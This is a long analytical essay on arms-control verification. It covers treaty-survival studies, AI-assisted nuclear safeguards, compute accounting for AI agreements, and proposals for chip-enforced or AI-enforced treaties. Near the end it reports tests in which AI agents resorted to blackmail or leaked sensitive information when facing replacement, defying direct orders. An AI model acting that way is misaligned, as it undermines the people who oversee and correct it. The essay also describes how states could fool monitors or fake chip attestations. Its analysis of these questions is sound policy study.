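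The reasoning concerns tariffs rather than missiles, and the exact figures depend on the assumptions, but it fits several rows of the table. The 2002 treaty wrote down cuts that President Bush already intended to make, and the 1963 ban left both sides free to keep testing underground. Their clean or nearly clean records are therefore weak evidence on whether a treaty that demanded more could do without inspectors. The BWC demanded little of the United States, which had already given up biological weapons, but a lot of the Soviet Union, which violated the treaty.

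Downs and colleagues suggest estimating a treaty's depth from the situation at the time of signing or from the earlier trend, and admit that both measures are crude. Both would also be hard to apply to arms control, where plans are secret and a government may build a weapon mainly to trade it away.

### What the systematic studies measured

Several researchers have compared many agreements at once, but most of them were studying something other than how long the agreements lasted.

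In *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, Kreps compiled a dataset of agreements proposed since 1945, with the dates of any signature and entry into force. She studied how an agreement's legal design affects its chances of taking effect.

Vaynman's data also concern how agreements begin. The book counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, from peace treaties that disarmed the loser to the NPT, so arms control has been only slightly more common than war between states. Vaynman (2014), an earlier doctoral dissertation with the same title, tested the argument on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. Changes of leadership and public unrest made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other causes. The type of monitoring depended on the states' past relations, as the theory predicted. These results help explain why some treaties have inspectors, but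 they don't show whether those treaties last.

*Governing Insecurity*, Andrew Reddie's 2019 dissertation, uses a new dataset to compare how verification, membership, type of agreement and expiry clauses affect compliance. Agreements with no verification ran a substantial risk of non-compliance, and so did those with the most stringent inspections. Stringent inspections may themselves lead to non-compliance, but the same pattern would appear if governments insist on them when they already distrust the other side.

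Other researchers have used *qualitative comparative analysis*, in which they record whether each case has certain features, then look for combinations of features that go with a particular outcome. The method suits small sets of cases, but coding one or two cases differently can change the result.

One analysis of this kind covers 24 American decisions between 1963 and 2021. It asks when the United States supported arms treaties and when it rejected or left them, and it considers four conditions: the president's party, the strength of conservative Republicans in the Senate, whether the treaty seemed one-sided, and whether the Cold War was over. The United States supported the treaty in 15 cases. Two combinations account for eight of the nine negative decisions:

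- A Democratic president faced a treaty that seemed one-sided. This covers SALT II, the landmine ban and the comprehensive test ban that the Senate rejected in 1999.
- A Republican president had a strong conservative bloc in the Senate. This covers the exits from the INF and Open Skies treaties, among others.

The ninth is the American exit from the ABM Treaty. The analysis can't explain it, because the same conditions held when the United States signed the 2002 treaty with Russia a few months later.

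The study covers one country's decisions and does not code how closely a treaty was inspected. It also can't measure how long treaties lasted, because it doesn't count years in which a president simply stayed in a treaty as cases. It is still relevant to how much evidence of a violation matters. Presidents Obama and Trump both concluded that Russia was violating the INF Treaty, but only Trump left. The quality of detection alone would leave much of that difference unexplained, although by Trump's time Russia had also deployed the missile.

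Lippert's thesis *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (2025) examines 22 agreements on non-nuclear forces, from the peace treaties after the First World War to the Minsk agreements on Ukraine. It scores success partly by how long an agreement lasted, and also by whether the parties still carry it out and whether they went to war and why. Thirteen agreements were successful, five were partly successful and four failed. Lippert acknowledges that some may look successful only because they are recent.

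Failure was most common when rival great powers accepted limits on their national forces without giving much authority to an outside body. The naval treaties of the 1930s, the INF Treaty and the CFE Treaty all fit this description. The last two were among the most closely inspected agreements ever made, but the rivals did the inspecting themselves. Many of the successes involved smaller rivals, or limits on one place, such as the Åland Islands in the Baltic. Agreements on Kosovo, Georgia and Ukraine shared the same features but had different outcomes, so the four conditions do not fully explain the results.

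Elsewhere in the thesis, Lippert scores each agreement on how much authority it handed to others. The overall score was only weakly associated with success, but the presence of third countries or international organisations was strongly associated with it. Neutral inspectors may well help, especially when the alternative is a rival's intelligence officers. But outsiders may also find it easier to gain access to smaller conflicts than to contests between great powers, so this comparison also has a selection problem.

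### The thesis on how long agreements last

Only Budlong's master's thesis, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (2021), tried to explain how long arms-control agreements in general last. Budlong started with the 48 agreements in Kreps's dataset and kept the 29 that had taken effect. Budlong recorded whether each had verification, a body for settling disputes, a nuclear-armed member and a provision for transferring technology, and counted an agreement as long-lived if it lasted more than 24 years.

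Budlong reports that a lack of verification was associated with long-lasting treaties, and suggests that there may be an ideal level of verification between too little and too much. Budlong stresses that this doesn't show cause, and the coding in the thesis makes even the association doubtful.

One problem with Budlong's thesis is that it counts an agreement as still in force after a later treaty replaces it. This makes START I long-lived, as well as the SALT I Interim Agreement, which had a five-year term. The 2002 treaty is counted as still in force in 2021, ten years after New START replaced it. The thesis also treats talks on a comprehensive test ban as an agreement in force since 1997, though the treaty has never taken effect.

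The 24-year cutoff causes a bigger problem. Seven of the 29 agreements count as short, all because they started too late to have passed 24 years by 2021, not because they collapsed early. The outcome therefore mostly reflects how long ago an agreement began.

Unverified agreements didn't do better in Budlong's own groups either. Of the eight agreements with verification, a dispute body and a nuclear-armed member but no technology transfer, seven were long-lived. The largest group had a nuclear-armed member but none of the other features, and six of its nine agreements were long-lived. The age problem affects both groups, so these figures can't show that verification helps, but they don't show that it hurts.

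The yes-or-no coding also puts the ABM Treaty, which relied on satellites, in the same category as the INF Treaty, which placed inspectors at factory gates. The 17 agreements without verification include groups of exporters such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members have no rival arsenal to check. Budlong acknowledges most of these limits and recommends that future work measure degrees of verification and use a *hazard model*, which estimates the chance that an agreement ends in a given year if it has survived until then.

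Such methods can include treaties that are still in force without assuming when they will end. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* used one to compare US treaties with presidential agreements, a comparison Koremenos criticised. Her objection applies here too, so a study of arms control would have to separate expiry from withdrawal. It would also have very few cases. Eight of the seventeen agreements in the table provided for inspectors or observation flights, and the United States and either the Soviet Union or Russia belonged to all eight.

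## What AI could add to inspection

In every agreement with inspections so far, people have had to interpret what the cameras, seals and satellites recorded. AI could do much of that work faster and might notice things people miss. It would directly improve only detection, and some inspectors already use it for that.

### Camera footage, satellite images and records

In 2021 the IAEA maintained more than 1,300 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities. They run day and night, and somebody has to review the pictures. In the European Union, inspectors from Euratom, the nuclear safeguards authority, do this in a video room in Luxembourg.

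Euratom is rolling out an AI tool that picks out the periods when something relevant may have happened, according to *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), a page from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The tool can cut the events an inspector must examine over six months from 700 to 11. Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, several of whom work for the IAEA, explain in *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (2026) that plants differ too much for one model to serve them all. Inspectors therefore train a small classifier for each camera, on top of a general image model.

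The 98 per cent cut is the developer's figure, and it measures saved work, not accuracy. The Joint Research Centre maintains that the tool still finds everything that matters, but its announcement gives no miss rate. Misses are the most serious errors here, and a presentation at an IAEA technical meeting recommended penalising them when training such systems. They are also hard to measure, because nobody has a large collection of filmed diversions to test on.

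Other tools are at an earlier stage. Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026), in *FatCat*, tried models that let a reviewer search footage by typing a description. They processed images from a training exercise overnight and showed the results to the participants. The participants liked the text search, but this tested its convenience more than its accuracy.

AI also helps the IAEA sort satellite images and scientific publications to check whether a state's declaration is complete, according to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. This could be AI's most valuable use, since checks on declared sites missed Iraq's secret programme. But experts at a January 2025 workshop advised the agency to develop its own benchmarks for satellite-image analysis, which suggests it lacked good ones. The IAEA's report on the workshop, *Artificial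 Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, adds that AI can't replace inspectors or recommend conclusions about a state.

AI is further from routine use for finding odd patterns in declarations and trade. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* still lists AI tools for advanced analysis among the capabilities the agency is seeking.

### Error rates from related work

Some error rates published in 2026 come from related fields, so they show what similar technology can do but not how well it would work in treaty inspection.

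*Computer vision-based neural networks for radioisotope identification in urban environments* (2026) tested ways of finding radioactive sources in cities. The best neural network detected 43 per cent of the sources with less than one false alarm an hour. Under stricter limits on false alarms, an older method that matches signals to templates held up better.

A detector for camera tampering, described in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026), raised 25 alarms in a set of clips that its developers checked. Thirteen were real and twelve false. In another set, they checked 69 of the 4,081 clips that had raised no alarm and found two misses. Two cases are too few for a reliable miss rate, but they show that the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that nothing happened.

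Better design can remove many false alarms. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a fire detector that mistook clouds and steam for smoke. Its developers cut false alarms from 52 to 4 per cent, mainly by requiring the same detection in several video frames. Nuclear inspectors could accept the short delay, since even their shortest timeliness goal is a month.

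### Why most alarms would be false

Violations are rare, so even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms. According to the IAEA (2025), its inspectors visited more than 1,300 facilities in 2024. Suppose an AI system checked 1,300 facilities every week, or 67,600 checks a year, and only one check covered a real diversion. If the system detected 99 per cent of diversions and raised a false alarm in 1 per cent of innocent checks, it would probably detect the diversion but would also raise about 676 false alarms. Apart from the number of facilities, these assumptions are invented.

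1. The system makes 67,599 innocent checks, and 1 per cent of them produce about 676 false alarms.
2. The one real diversion produces an alarm 99 per cent of the time.
3. Inspectors therefore receive about 677 alarms a year, and the chance that any one of them is real is about 0.15 per cent, or one in 684.

In general, the chance that an alarm is real is

pv / [pv + f(1 − v)],

where p is the detection probability, f is the false-alarm rate, and v is the share of checks that cover a real violation.

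| Detection probability | False-alarm rate | False alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 676 | 0.07% |
| 99% | 1% | 676 | 0.15% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 68 | 1.4% |
| 99% | 0.001% | 0.7 | 59% |

Even if the detection probability doubled, almost every alarm would still be false. Most alarms would be real only if the false-alarm rate fell to around one in 100,000, and confirming a rate that low would take several years of records from every facility.

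Whether 676 false alarms are a problem depends on what people do with them. An inspectorate could probably review 13 a week on a screen, and if it dismissed them correctly, the system would still save a great deal of work. A government could not make 13 accusations a week against a rival. The system can therefore help inspectors decide where to look even if it is useless for deciding who has cheated.

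A second, independent check with the same 1 per cent false-alarm rate would leave about seven false alarms a year. In practice, the same harmless event might trigger both checks. Unusual maintenance, for example, could look suspicious on camera and produce odd entries in the plant's accounts.

Frequent false alarms could also weaken the response to a real violation, because officials who have dismissed hundreds of alarms may be slow to believe the next one. In the toy case, better detection would then raise p while lowering r, the chance of a response.

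A state that wants to cheat can make all this worse by learning what sets off the system and avoiding it, or by setting it off so often that inspectors stop paying attention. The IAEA workshop noted that AI may also be used in enrichment and reprocessing, and the Oak Ridge report warns of manipulated satellite images. An error rate measured on ordinary footage may therefore understate the system's errors when a state is trying to deceive inspectors.

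### An AI system for the biological weapons ban

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The offer was surprising because the United States had rejected an inspection protocol for the convention in 2001.

Little has followed in public. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a specialist's blog post, reports that Washington submitted no working paper on the idea to the members' meetings that December. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, instead spoke at a lunchtime event in Geneva. He suggested that AI could help members complete their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification again at the end of his speech but did not connect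 it to AI.

The BWC gives AI little information to analyse because members have no duty to admit inspectors. The proposed system could improve how members compare the information they do have, but it "cannot create a verification regime that the convention has not yet agreed to", according to the Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* Members were still negotiating over compliance and verification in August 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported that they had five negotiating days left to finish their recommendations for a review conference in 2027.

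### Technology with civilian and military uses

Biology is hard to inspect partly because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that almost all military technology has some civilian use, and that two features determine how much trouble this causes. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. *Integration* is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to see more when distinguishability is low, and they learn more about things the treaty doesn't cover when integration is high.

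Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapon technologies and found four patterns.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to a treaty | Warships and aircraft: inspection reveals a lot, but less of it is needed |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: close inspection is needed, but states can usually tolerate it | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: a "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

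They set politics aside to isolate the effect of technology, and they don't claim that technology settles the matter. Still, the table shows where AI monitoring might help most. Better analysis could make a technology easier to distinguish from outside, for example by recognising patterns in how a site operates. But it would not reduce integration, so inspectors who still had to enter would learn just as much about everything else at the site.

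### Checking rules about AI

Verifying rules about AI itself would be a separate problem. Governments might agree, for example, that nobody may train a model with more than a certain amount of computing unless the other governments have been told. Inspectors would then have to find out what thousands of chips had been doing.

Baker thinks that nuclear experience offers some encouragement. In his 2023 study he argues that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than ones that nuclear inspectors had managed:

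- **Secrecy.** States would have to disclose the locations of data centres, but the United States and the Soviet Union disclosed the locations of their nuclear bases. Methods that protect models and data would still have to be developed.
- **Cost.** His rough calculations put the direct cost of inspecting large data centres at or below what states accept for nuclear safeguards.
- **Precedent.** The strongest nuclear systems all followed weaker ones, so governments should start with a limited system that they can expand. Safeguards began with research reactors, and inspectors went to intermediate-range missile sites before long-range ones.

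The last lesson is the most persuasive, but the early gaps were still dangerous. The IAEA received stronger powers only after Iraq had come close to a bomb. Baker also reports that the strongest nuclear verification systems detected the few known attempts at serious violations, though detecting the 9M729 took years. He notes that governments treated AI security as a fairly low priority, which would make them less willing to accept costly inspection.

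To verify an agreement on AI, as in nuclear safeguards, inspectors must check that a state's declared uses of its chips are correct and that it has no undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from RAND, an American research institute, identifies six "layers" of verification that could do this for computing that uses thousands of advanced chips over several months. Each complete layer is meant to be able to verify compliance on its own.

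| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip records its own activity for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but they can't yet withstand a determined state |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research and new equipment |
| Power and other physical sensors | Readings show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs research and trusted computers for the analysis |
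| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately | Nearly ready; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Nearly ready; effectiveness unclear |
| Intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted signals and hacking | In use for other treaties; effectiveness unclear |

The verification layers that could provide the most detail are the least ready. Those that rely on personnel need little new technology, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A defection exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme, but nobody could have planned on it.

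*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI. It starts with how to locate chips. If governments allowed it, inspectors could immediately visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. Remote methods would need more work. A chip could prove roughly where it is by how quickly it answers servers around the world, but a state that extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answers. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and a hidden data centre may be hard to find.

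The next step is *compute accounting*, which resembles the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days.

1. The chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours.
2. The owner declares the work that used them, and inspectors re-run a sample of it on computers that both sides trust.
3. The inspectors can account for 96 per cent, which leaves 288,000 chip-hours unexplained.
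4. If a banned training run needs 2 million chip-hours, this data centre can't have hidden one on its own.

But ten such data centres would leave 2.88 million chip-hours unexplained, enough for a banned training run if the data centres could train one model together. Inspectors have the same problem accounting for plutonium at large reprocessing plants. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can leave each small group of chips, so that the group can answer users' questions but can't efficiently join a distributed training run.

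Most of these methods are still proposals. Scher and Thiergart expect the vast majority to need years of research, but say that access to data centres could often substitute for the missing technology. An early agreement is therefore possible only if states accept more foreign inspectors at the sites they most want to protect.

### An inspector that gives only a yes or no

An AI system that examines everything and reports only "compliant" or "not compliant" might avoid the transparency–security trade-off. American negotiators used the same idea during the INF talks when they devised a sensor for a Soviet missile plant. Some current chips have protected areas that run only code both sides have approved, without showing either side the other's data. Scher and Thiergart doubt that these areas are secure enough against a powerful state. They also think AI would have to develop favourably for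 both sides to trust an AI evaluator.

Even a secure system would reveal some information. If the watching state could choose its questions, it could ask whether a site had used more than a given number of chip-hours and then adjust the number after each answer. Ten answers would narrow the range of possible figures to 1/1,024 of its original size. Fixing the question in advance would prevent this, but an answer after every training run would still show how often a laboratory trains models.

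Daley (2026) calls this kind of leak *collateral inference* in *Proving the Negative*, an article in War on the Rocks. A rival can combine modest compliance reports with satellite images, power use, hiring and published research to estimate when a new model will be ready or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips. It can also store the reports and analyse them again later with better systems. The inspected state therefore has to consider what today's data might reveal in ten years, which is very hard to judge.

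A one-word verdict is also poor evidence. If violations are rare, most "not compliant" results may be false, and a government that acted on one would have nothing to show its allies or the accused. For evidence, it would have to ask for the underlying data, which the design was supposed to keep secret. An AI that answers only yes or no would probably work best for narrow questions about easily identified objects, where errors are rare and a person can check a disputed result without learning much else.

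### When one improvement causes another problem

Daley's main argument is that solving one of these problems for AI can make another worse. He imagines an agreement between the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size. Neither would have to stop building AI, but each would get some warning of what the other was doing. The difficulty grows in steps:

1. The inspected state fears espionage and restricts the data it provides.
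2. The watching state becomes less certain that the other is complying.
3. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter verification.
4. Stricter verification requires more access, which increases the fear of espionage.

Better AI analysis speeds this up, because it helps the watching state detect violations but also helps it infer secrets from the same data.

The third step has happened before. A state can weaken the seismic signal of an underground nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity. Opponents of a complete test ban assumed this would be fairly easy, while supporters emphasised the difficulty and the risk of getting caught. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, concludes that science could limit the range of reasonable answers but could not determine how much risk was acceptable.

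The cycle is plausible but not inevitable. In the INF talks, fear of espionage led the United States to reduce its inspection demands, and the two sides still reached a treaty. Daley also assumes that both countries want warning badly enough to accept some monitoring. A country that expects a lasting advantage from a secret lead has little reason to accept any.

His first remedy is *filterability*, which means that inspectors should be able to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile government. An agreed filter also can't restrict what intelligence agencies learn elsewhere.

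Daley also wants the two sides to test monitoring methods together before they negotiate. Scientists did this for nuclear tests over two decades, and their work later became part of the comprehensive test ban's verification system. AI inspectors would have less time, because the amount of computing needed for a given ability keeps changing. More efficient training could let a developer stay below the limit and still build a model it was meant to catch. Some systems also gain abilities by using more computing when they answer questions, without a new training run. Inspectors would have what Daley calls "information, not a warning" if they discovered a banned run only after its developer had finished and copied the model.

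## Whether AI could make treaties enforce themselves

Inspectors who discover a banned training run after it has finished can't undo it, so some researchers want AI to enforce treaties as well as monitor them. They propose AI systems that refuse to carry out violations, or an AI powerful enough to punish any state that commits one. People often confuse these ideas with the simpler claim that AI will detect every violation, but they work in different ways.

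An AI that detected cheating would leave states free to cheat but could make cheating a bad choice, which is how a self-enforcing agreement works. An AI that refused to help states cheat would take away some of the means, even from a state that still wanted to cheat. An AI that punished states would be a new authority over them, so a treaty it upheld by force would be more like a contract backed by a court than a self-enforcing agreement.

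### When detection is enough

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would ban artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. According to its preamble, the treaty's stability "relies on the ability to verify the compliance of all Parties". In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project wrote as a recommendation, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040.

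*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises an interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo of that project argues that governments could verify a deal on AI. Kokotajlo, who advocates the plan, estimates that about 99 per cent of the computing that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and that monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new one. The people behind the plan put the chance that governments adopt something like it at only 5 to 20 per cent.

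Whether detection would be enough depends on what a cheater expects to gain before the other side reacts. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a study commissioned by ARIA, a British research funding agency, use a simple model to work this out. Two states have agreed to limit AI. Either can secretly defect, and once the other notices, it abandons the limits too and they race. The average payoffs are:

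- 1 for each state if both comply
- W(1 − d)q for the state that defects first
- W(1 − d)(1 − q) for the other state

Here W is the value of winning the race compared with keeping the agreement, d is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, and q is the first defector's chance of winning if it doesn't. Losing the race counts as 0, and so does a catastrophe. Compliance therefore pays when

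W(1 − d)q < 1.

Aarne and Petrie assume that states value winning at most 1.5 times as much as the agreement, and that the risk of catastrophe is at least 10 per cent. The agreement then holds if the first defector's chance of winning is below 74 per cent. This limit depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Value of winning (W) | Risk of catastrophe (d) | The agreement holds if q is below |
|---|---|---|
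| 1.5 | 10% | 0.74 |
| 1.5 | 5% | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 35% | Any value |
| 2 | 10% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.37 |

Detection affects only q. If two equally strong states notice each other's violations at once, neither gets a head start and q is about 0.5. When W is 3 and d is 10 per cent, defecting is still worth 3 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 1.35, which is above 1, so the agreement fails. Between equals, detection can't save the agreement once W(1 − d) reaches 2. When W(1 − d) is below 1, meaning d is greater than 1 − 1/W, the agreement holds without any detection, because racing is too dangerous even for a state sure to win. (The threshold is printed in the paper as 1/W, which doesn't follow from the paper's own inequality.) Between equals, detection therefore decides the outcome only when W(1 − d) is between 1 and 2.

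The choice of 1.5 for W therefore matters more than the quality of the monitoring. Aarne and Petrie chose it as a compromise. A government that cared only about keeping its present position would have a W near 1, while one that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size would have a W between 2 and 10. Aarne and Petrie base the 10 per cent risk partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate for an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 per cent. But each government will act on its own leaders' estimate of the risk. If they think it is close to zero and W is 3, the agreement fails even with perfect detection.

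In the model, losing the race is also no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since a state would rather be dominated by a rival than destroyed. If losing were worth 0.3, the limit on q in their example would fall from 0.74 to 0.68.

A state that is already ahead has less reason to sign. If it has an 80 per cent chance of winning without an agreement, W is 1.5 and d is 10 per cent, racing is worth 1.08. Even with perfect monitoring, which would not reduce its lead, it would stay out unless its rival offered concessions that made the agreement worth more than that.

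Like Coe and Vaynman's model, this one holds its values fixed, but a real agreement might change them. If a pause gave researchers time to make AI safer, d would fall. With W at 2, a fall in d from 33 to 10 per cent lowers the limit on q from 0.75 to 0.56, so an agreement that made AI safer could become less stable.

### A draft that leaves punishment to states

In the model, the other side always responds to a violation. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement that leaves the response to governments. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the United States and China would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations. By 2025, about 30 models had used more than ten times that amount. Governments would move every cluster of more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000, into monitored buildings.

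An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would approve challenge inspections by consensus. This means a country suspected of a violation could apparently block an inspection of its own sites, which it can't do under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The draft also lets members respond to credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. They could impose sanctions and, in an emergency or after trying everything else, carry out targeted cyber or military attacks, which the Council would then review. This threat might deter a small country, but it is less convincing between two nuclear powers. The United States decided against bombing North Korea's reactor site in 1994, even though North Korea had not yet tested a bomb.

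A member could leave with 12 months' notice, compared with three months under New START. During that year it would have to cooperate with steps to ensure it could not build superintelligence. A state leaving in order to build superintelligence would have little reason to cooperate, and the other members would again have to decide how to force it to comply.

The full text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also lists the agreement's drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, verification might leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer. In a conference paper with the same title, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) judge that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but say the political will does not exist.

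### Rules built into the chips

Aarne and Petrie propose attaching a sealed processor to each AI chip to prove what the chip has been doing. They compare two kinds of agreement that could use these processors. In a *verification-based* agreement, the processors report on compliance but do not stop a state from breaking the rules, so other states have to respond to any violations. In a *ruleset-based* agreement, the chips block banned work, such as training a model above a certain size before it has passed safety checks.

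Rules about AI would need frequent changes, so the authors suggest a procedure for updating them:

1. A small group of approvers, probably major states, agrees on a new set of rules.
2. Each approver signs the update with its own secret cryptographic key, and the chips accept it only with every signature.
3. The update works for a limited time, such as three months, and users then have to install the next one.
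4. If the approvers can't agree on a new update, a majority of them can extend the old one.

Such an agreement is attractive mainly because no state could abandon it suddenly. A state that wanted to leave would first have to make new chips without the processor, which would give the others time to react. A treaty's notice period is also meant to give them time, but a state can spend it preparing its breakout.

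Aarne and Petrie nonetheless think a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable than one enforced by the chips themselves. If a state secretly found a flaw that unlocked a large number of its chips, its rivals would still be bound by the rules on theirs, and it could refuse to sign any update that would free them. In the model, this raises q. Under a verification-based agreement, the injured side can abandon the rules as soon as it notices the violation, so the cheater's lead is smaller. Aarne and Petrie make an exception for a violation that could be decisive within hours, which they did not consider very plausible when they wrote in 2025.

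Hardware also can't detect everything a treaty might forbid. A chip would have difficulty detecting that it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was carrying parcels or bombs. States would still need inspectors, because someone could tamper with the chips or make unlocked ones. One proposed safeguard is to pick one in every thousand finished devices at random and test it in detail. If a factory added 1,000 compromised chips, these tests would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one.

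Chips that blocked prohibited uses would therefore reduce the need for punishment, but enforcement would still depend on detection. Governments would also have to let foreign observers into their chip factories, and keep letting them in. States might be more reluctant to sign than with an ordinary treaty, because each would be giving its rivals some control over machines its economy relied on.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

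Governments could also design software to refuse some orders. The law article *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that would carry out tasks on their own and follow their government's orders unless an order would break a designated treaty. The proposal extends an earlier idea for agents that refuse to break domestic law.

Being able to show that its AI agents would refuse to break a treaty would help an honest government too. An agent that is loyal but indifferent to law might break a treaty without orders because it calculated that this would benefit its government. Other governments could not tell this from deliberate cheating and might assume the worst. Without that evidence, an honest government could struggle to prove its good faith.

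Ordinary AI agents might also remove a check on cheating that has worked in the past. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, fear prosecution or tell outsiders. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from a defector, and a programme staffed largely by obedient AI agents would have fewer people who could defect. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which people got others to cheat for them without explicitly asking, and machines went along with this much more often than human agents did.

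If treaty-following agents worked as intended, inspectors might not have to watch everything a government did with them. That would reduce the transparency–security trade-off and make it easier for states to keep accepting inspection. But inspectors would still have to check that the declared agents followed the treaty and that there were no undeclared ones. A government could run unrestricted AI at an undeclared site, as Iraq did with its enrichment work, or have people do the prohibited work.

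The agents would also have to interpret the treaty. Russia's tests of the 9M729 appear to have combined two kinds of flight, each lawful on its own, and an agent overseeing only one kind would have had no reason to refuse. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that agents could apply the usual international rules for interpreting treaties, or that governments could set up special bodies to settle disputes. This would help if both sides accepted the answers. The Standing Consultative Commission settled disputes over silos and shelters in this way, but not the one over the SS-25.

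AI agents that refused to help break a treaty would also not stop a government from leaving it. An agent that followed the ABM Treaty faithfully could have helped draft the American notice of withdrawal in 2001, because the treaty allowed withdrawal.

### An AI with the power to punish

*Freeing Thucydides*, a short, self-described speculative post from 2026, argues for an AI enforcer and credits the central idea to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. The title refers to the Thucydides trap, the danger of war when a rising power threatens an established one. The post argues that rival states would all save money by disarming but face a commitment problem, because none can guarantee that it will keep its promise. Within a country, the government solves this problem by punishing people who break contracts. No world institution does this for states, because rivals would not trust one with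 enough weapons. They might trust an AI with those weapons if its builders could guarantee that it would follow agreed rules indefinitely.

The post's strongest point is that verification would not have to be perfect. Very capable AI systems could examine each other's internal workings or train a successor together. Some doubt would remain, but states might accept it if the alternative was a catastrophic war. This is consistent with Coe and Vaynman's finding that states need less monitoring when they have more to lose if a deal ends.

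Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes how such an enforcer might work. The United States and China could jointly create a military force commanded by AI systems they had designed together, and strong enough to deter either country from breaking a deal. Alternatively, each government could authorize its own AI to retaliate against a violation, even when its leaders would prefer not to. Forethought compares this with the Dead Hand, a system for mutually assured destruction, but says that AI could keep the response proportionate to the breach.

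Either design would make a response more certain, which the INF Treaty needed. A joint force would also make a treaty depend much less on whether each party still preferred it, because a party that had changed its mind could not safely leave. Governments would find this hard to accept, since they have put withdrawal clauses in almost every arms treaty. *Freeing Thucydides* points out that American states and members of the European Union have handed powers to a higher authority. But the EU has a withdrawal clause, which Britain used, and it took a civil war to settle whether American states could leave.

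Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, considers a more modest role for AI. An arbitrator could check whether each party intended to keep its promises without punishing anyone, which states might find easier to accept. It would probably have to be far more capable than the systems it was judging. Leskelä doubts that even this would always be enough, since people can't predict a salamander's next move from a snapshot of its brain, despite having vastly larger brains. The arbitrator might also cost more than the agreements it made possible were worth. Leskelä also warns that anything that makes promises more believable makes threats more believable too.

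Governments would have to trust an AI that enforces a treaty, and they have reasons not to. In tests that *Treaty-Following AI* cites, leading AI agents resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information when they faced replacement by a newer version or when their original goal changed. They often did so despite direct orders not to.

*Freeing Thucydides* replies that leaders will come to trust AI by using it. Once armies and economies depend on AI systems, leaders will already be taking advice from them, and an agreement only has to be better than the alternative. This is plausible for a government's own systems, but less so for an enforcer that two rivals have to trust equally, since each would worry that the other had secretly influenced it. Forethought answers that an AI's motives could, in principle, be easy to verify because both sides had designed them. Nobody can do this yet, so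 this answer depends on future research. The tests of AI agents are a good reason not to give such systems control of weapons, though they don't show that the research will fail.

### Faster change and earlier deals

Powerful AI could also worsen commitment problems by shifting the balance of power faster than anything before it. *Freeing Thucydides* accepts this but argues that higher stakes also put more pressure on states to negotiate. A comment on the post suggests that rivals might instead find the uncertainty intolerable and fight.

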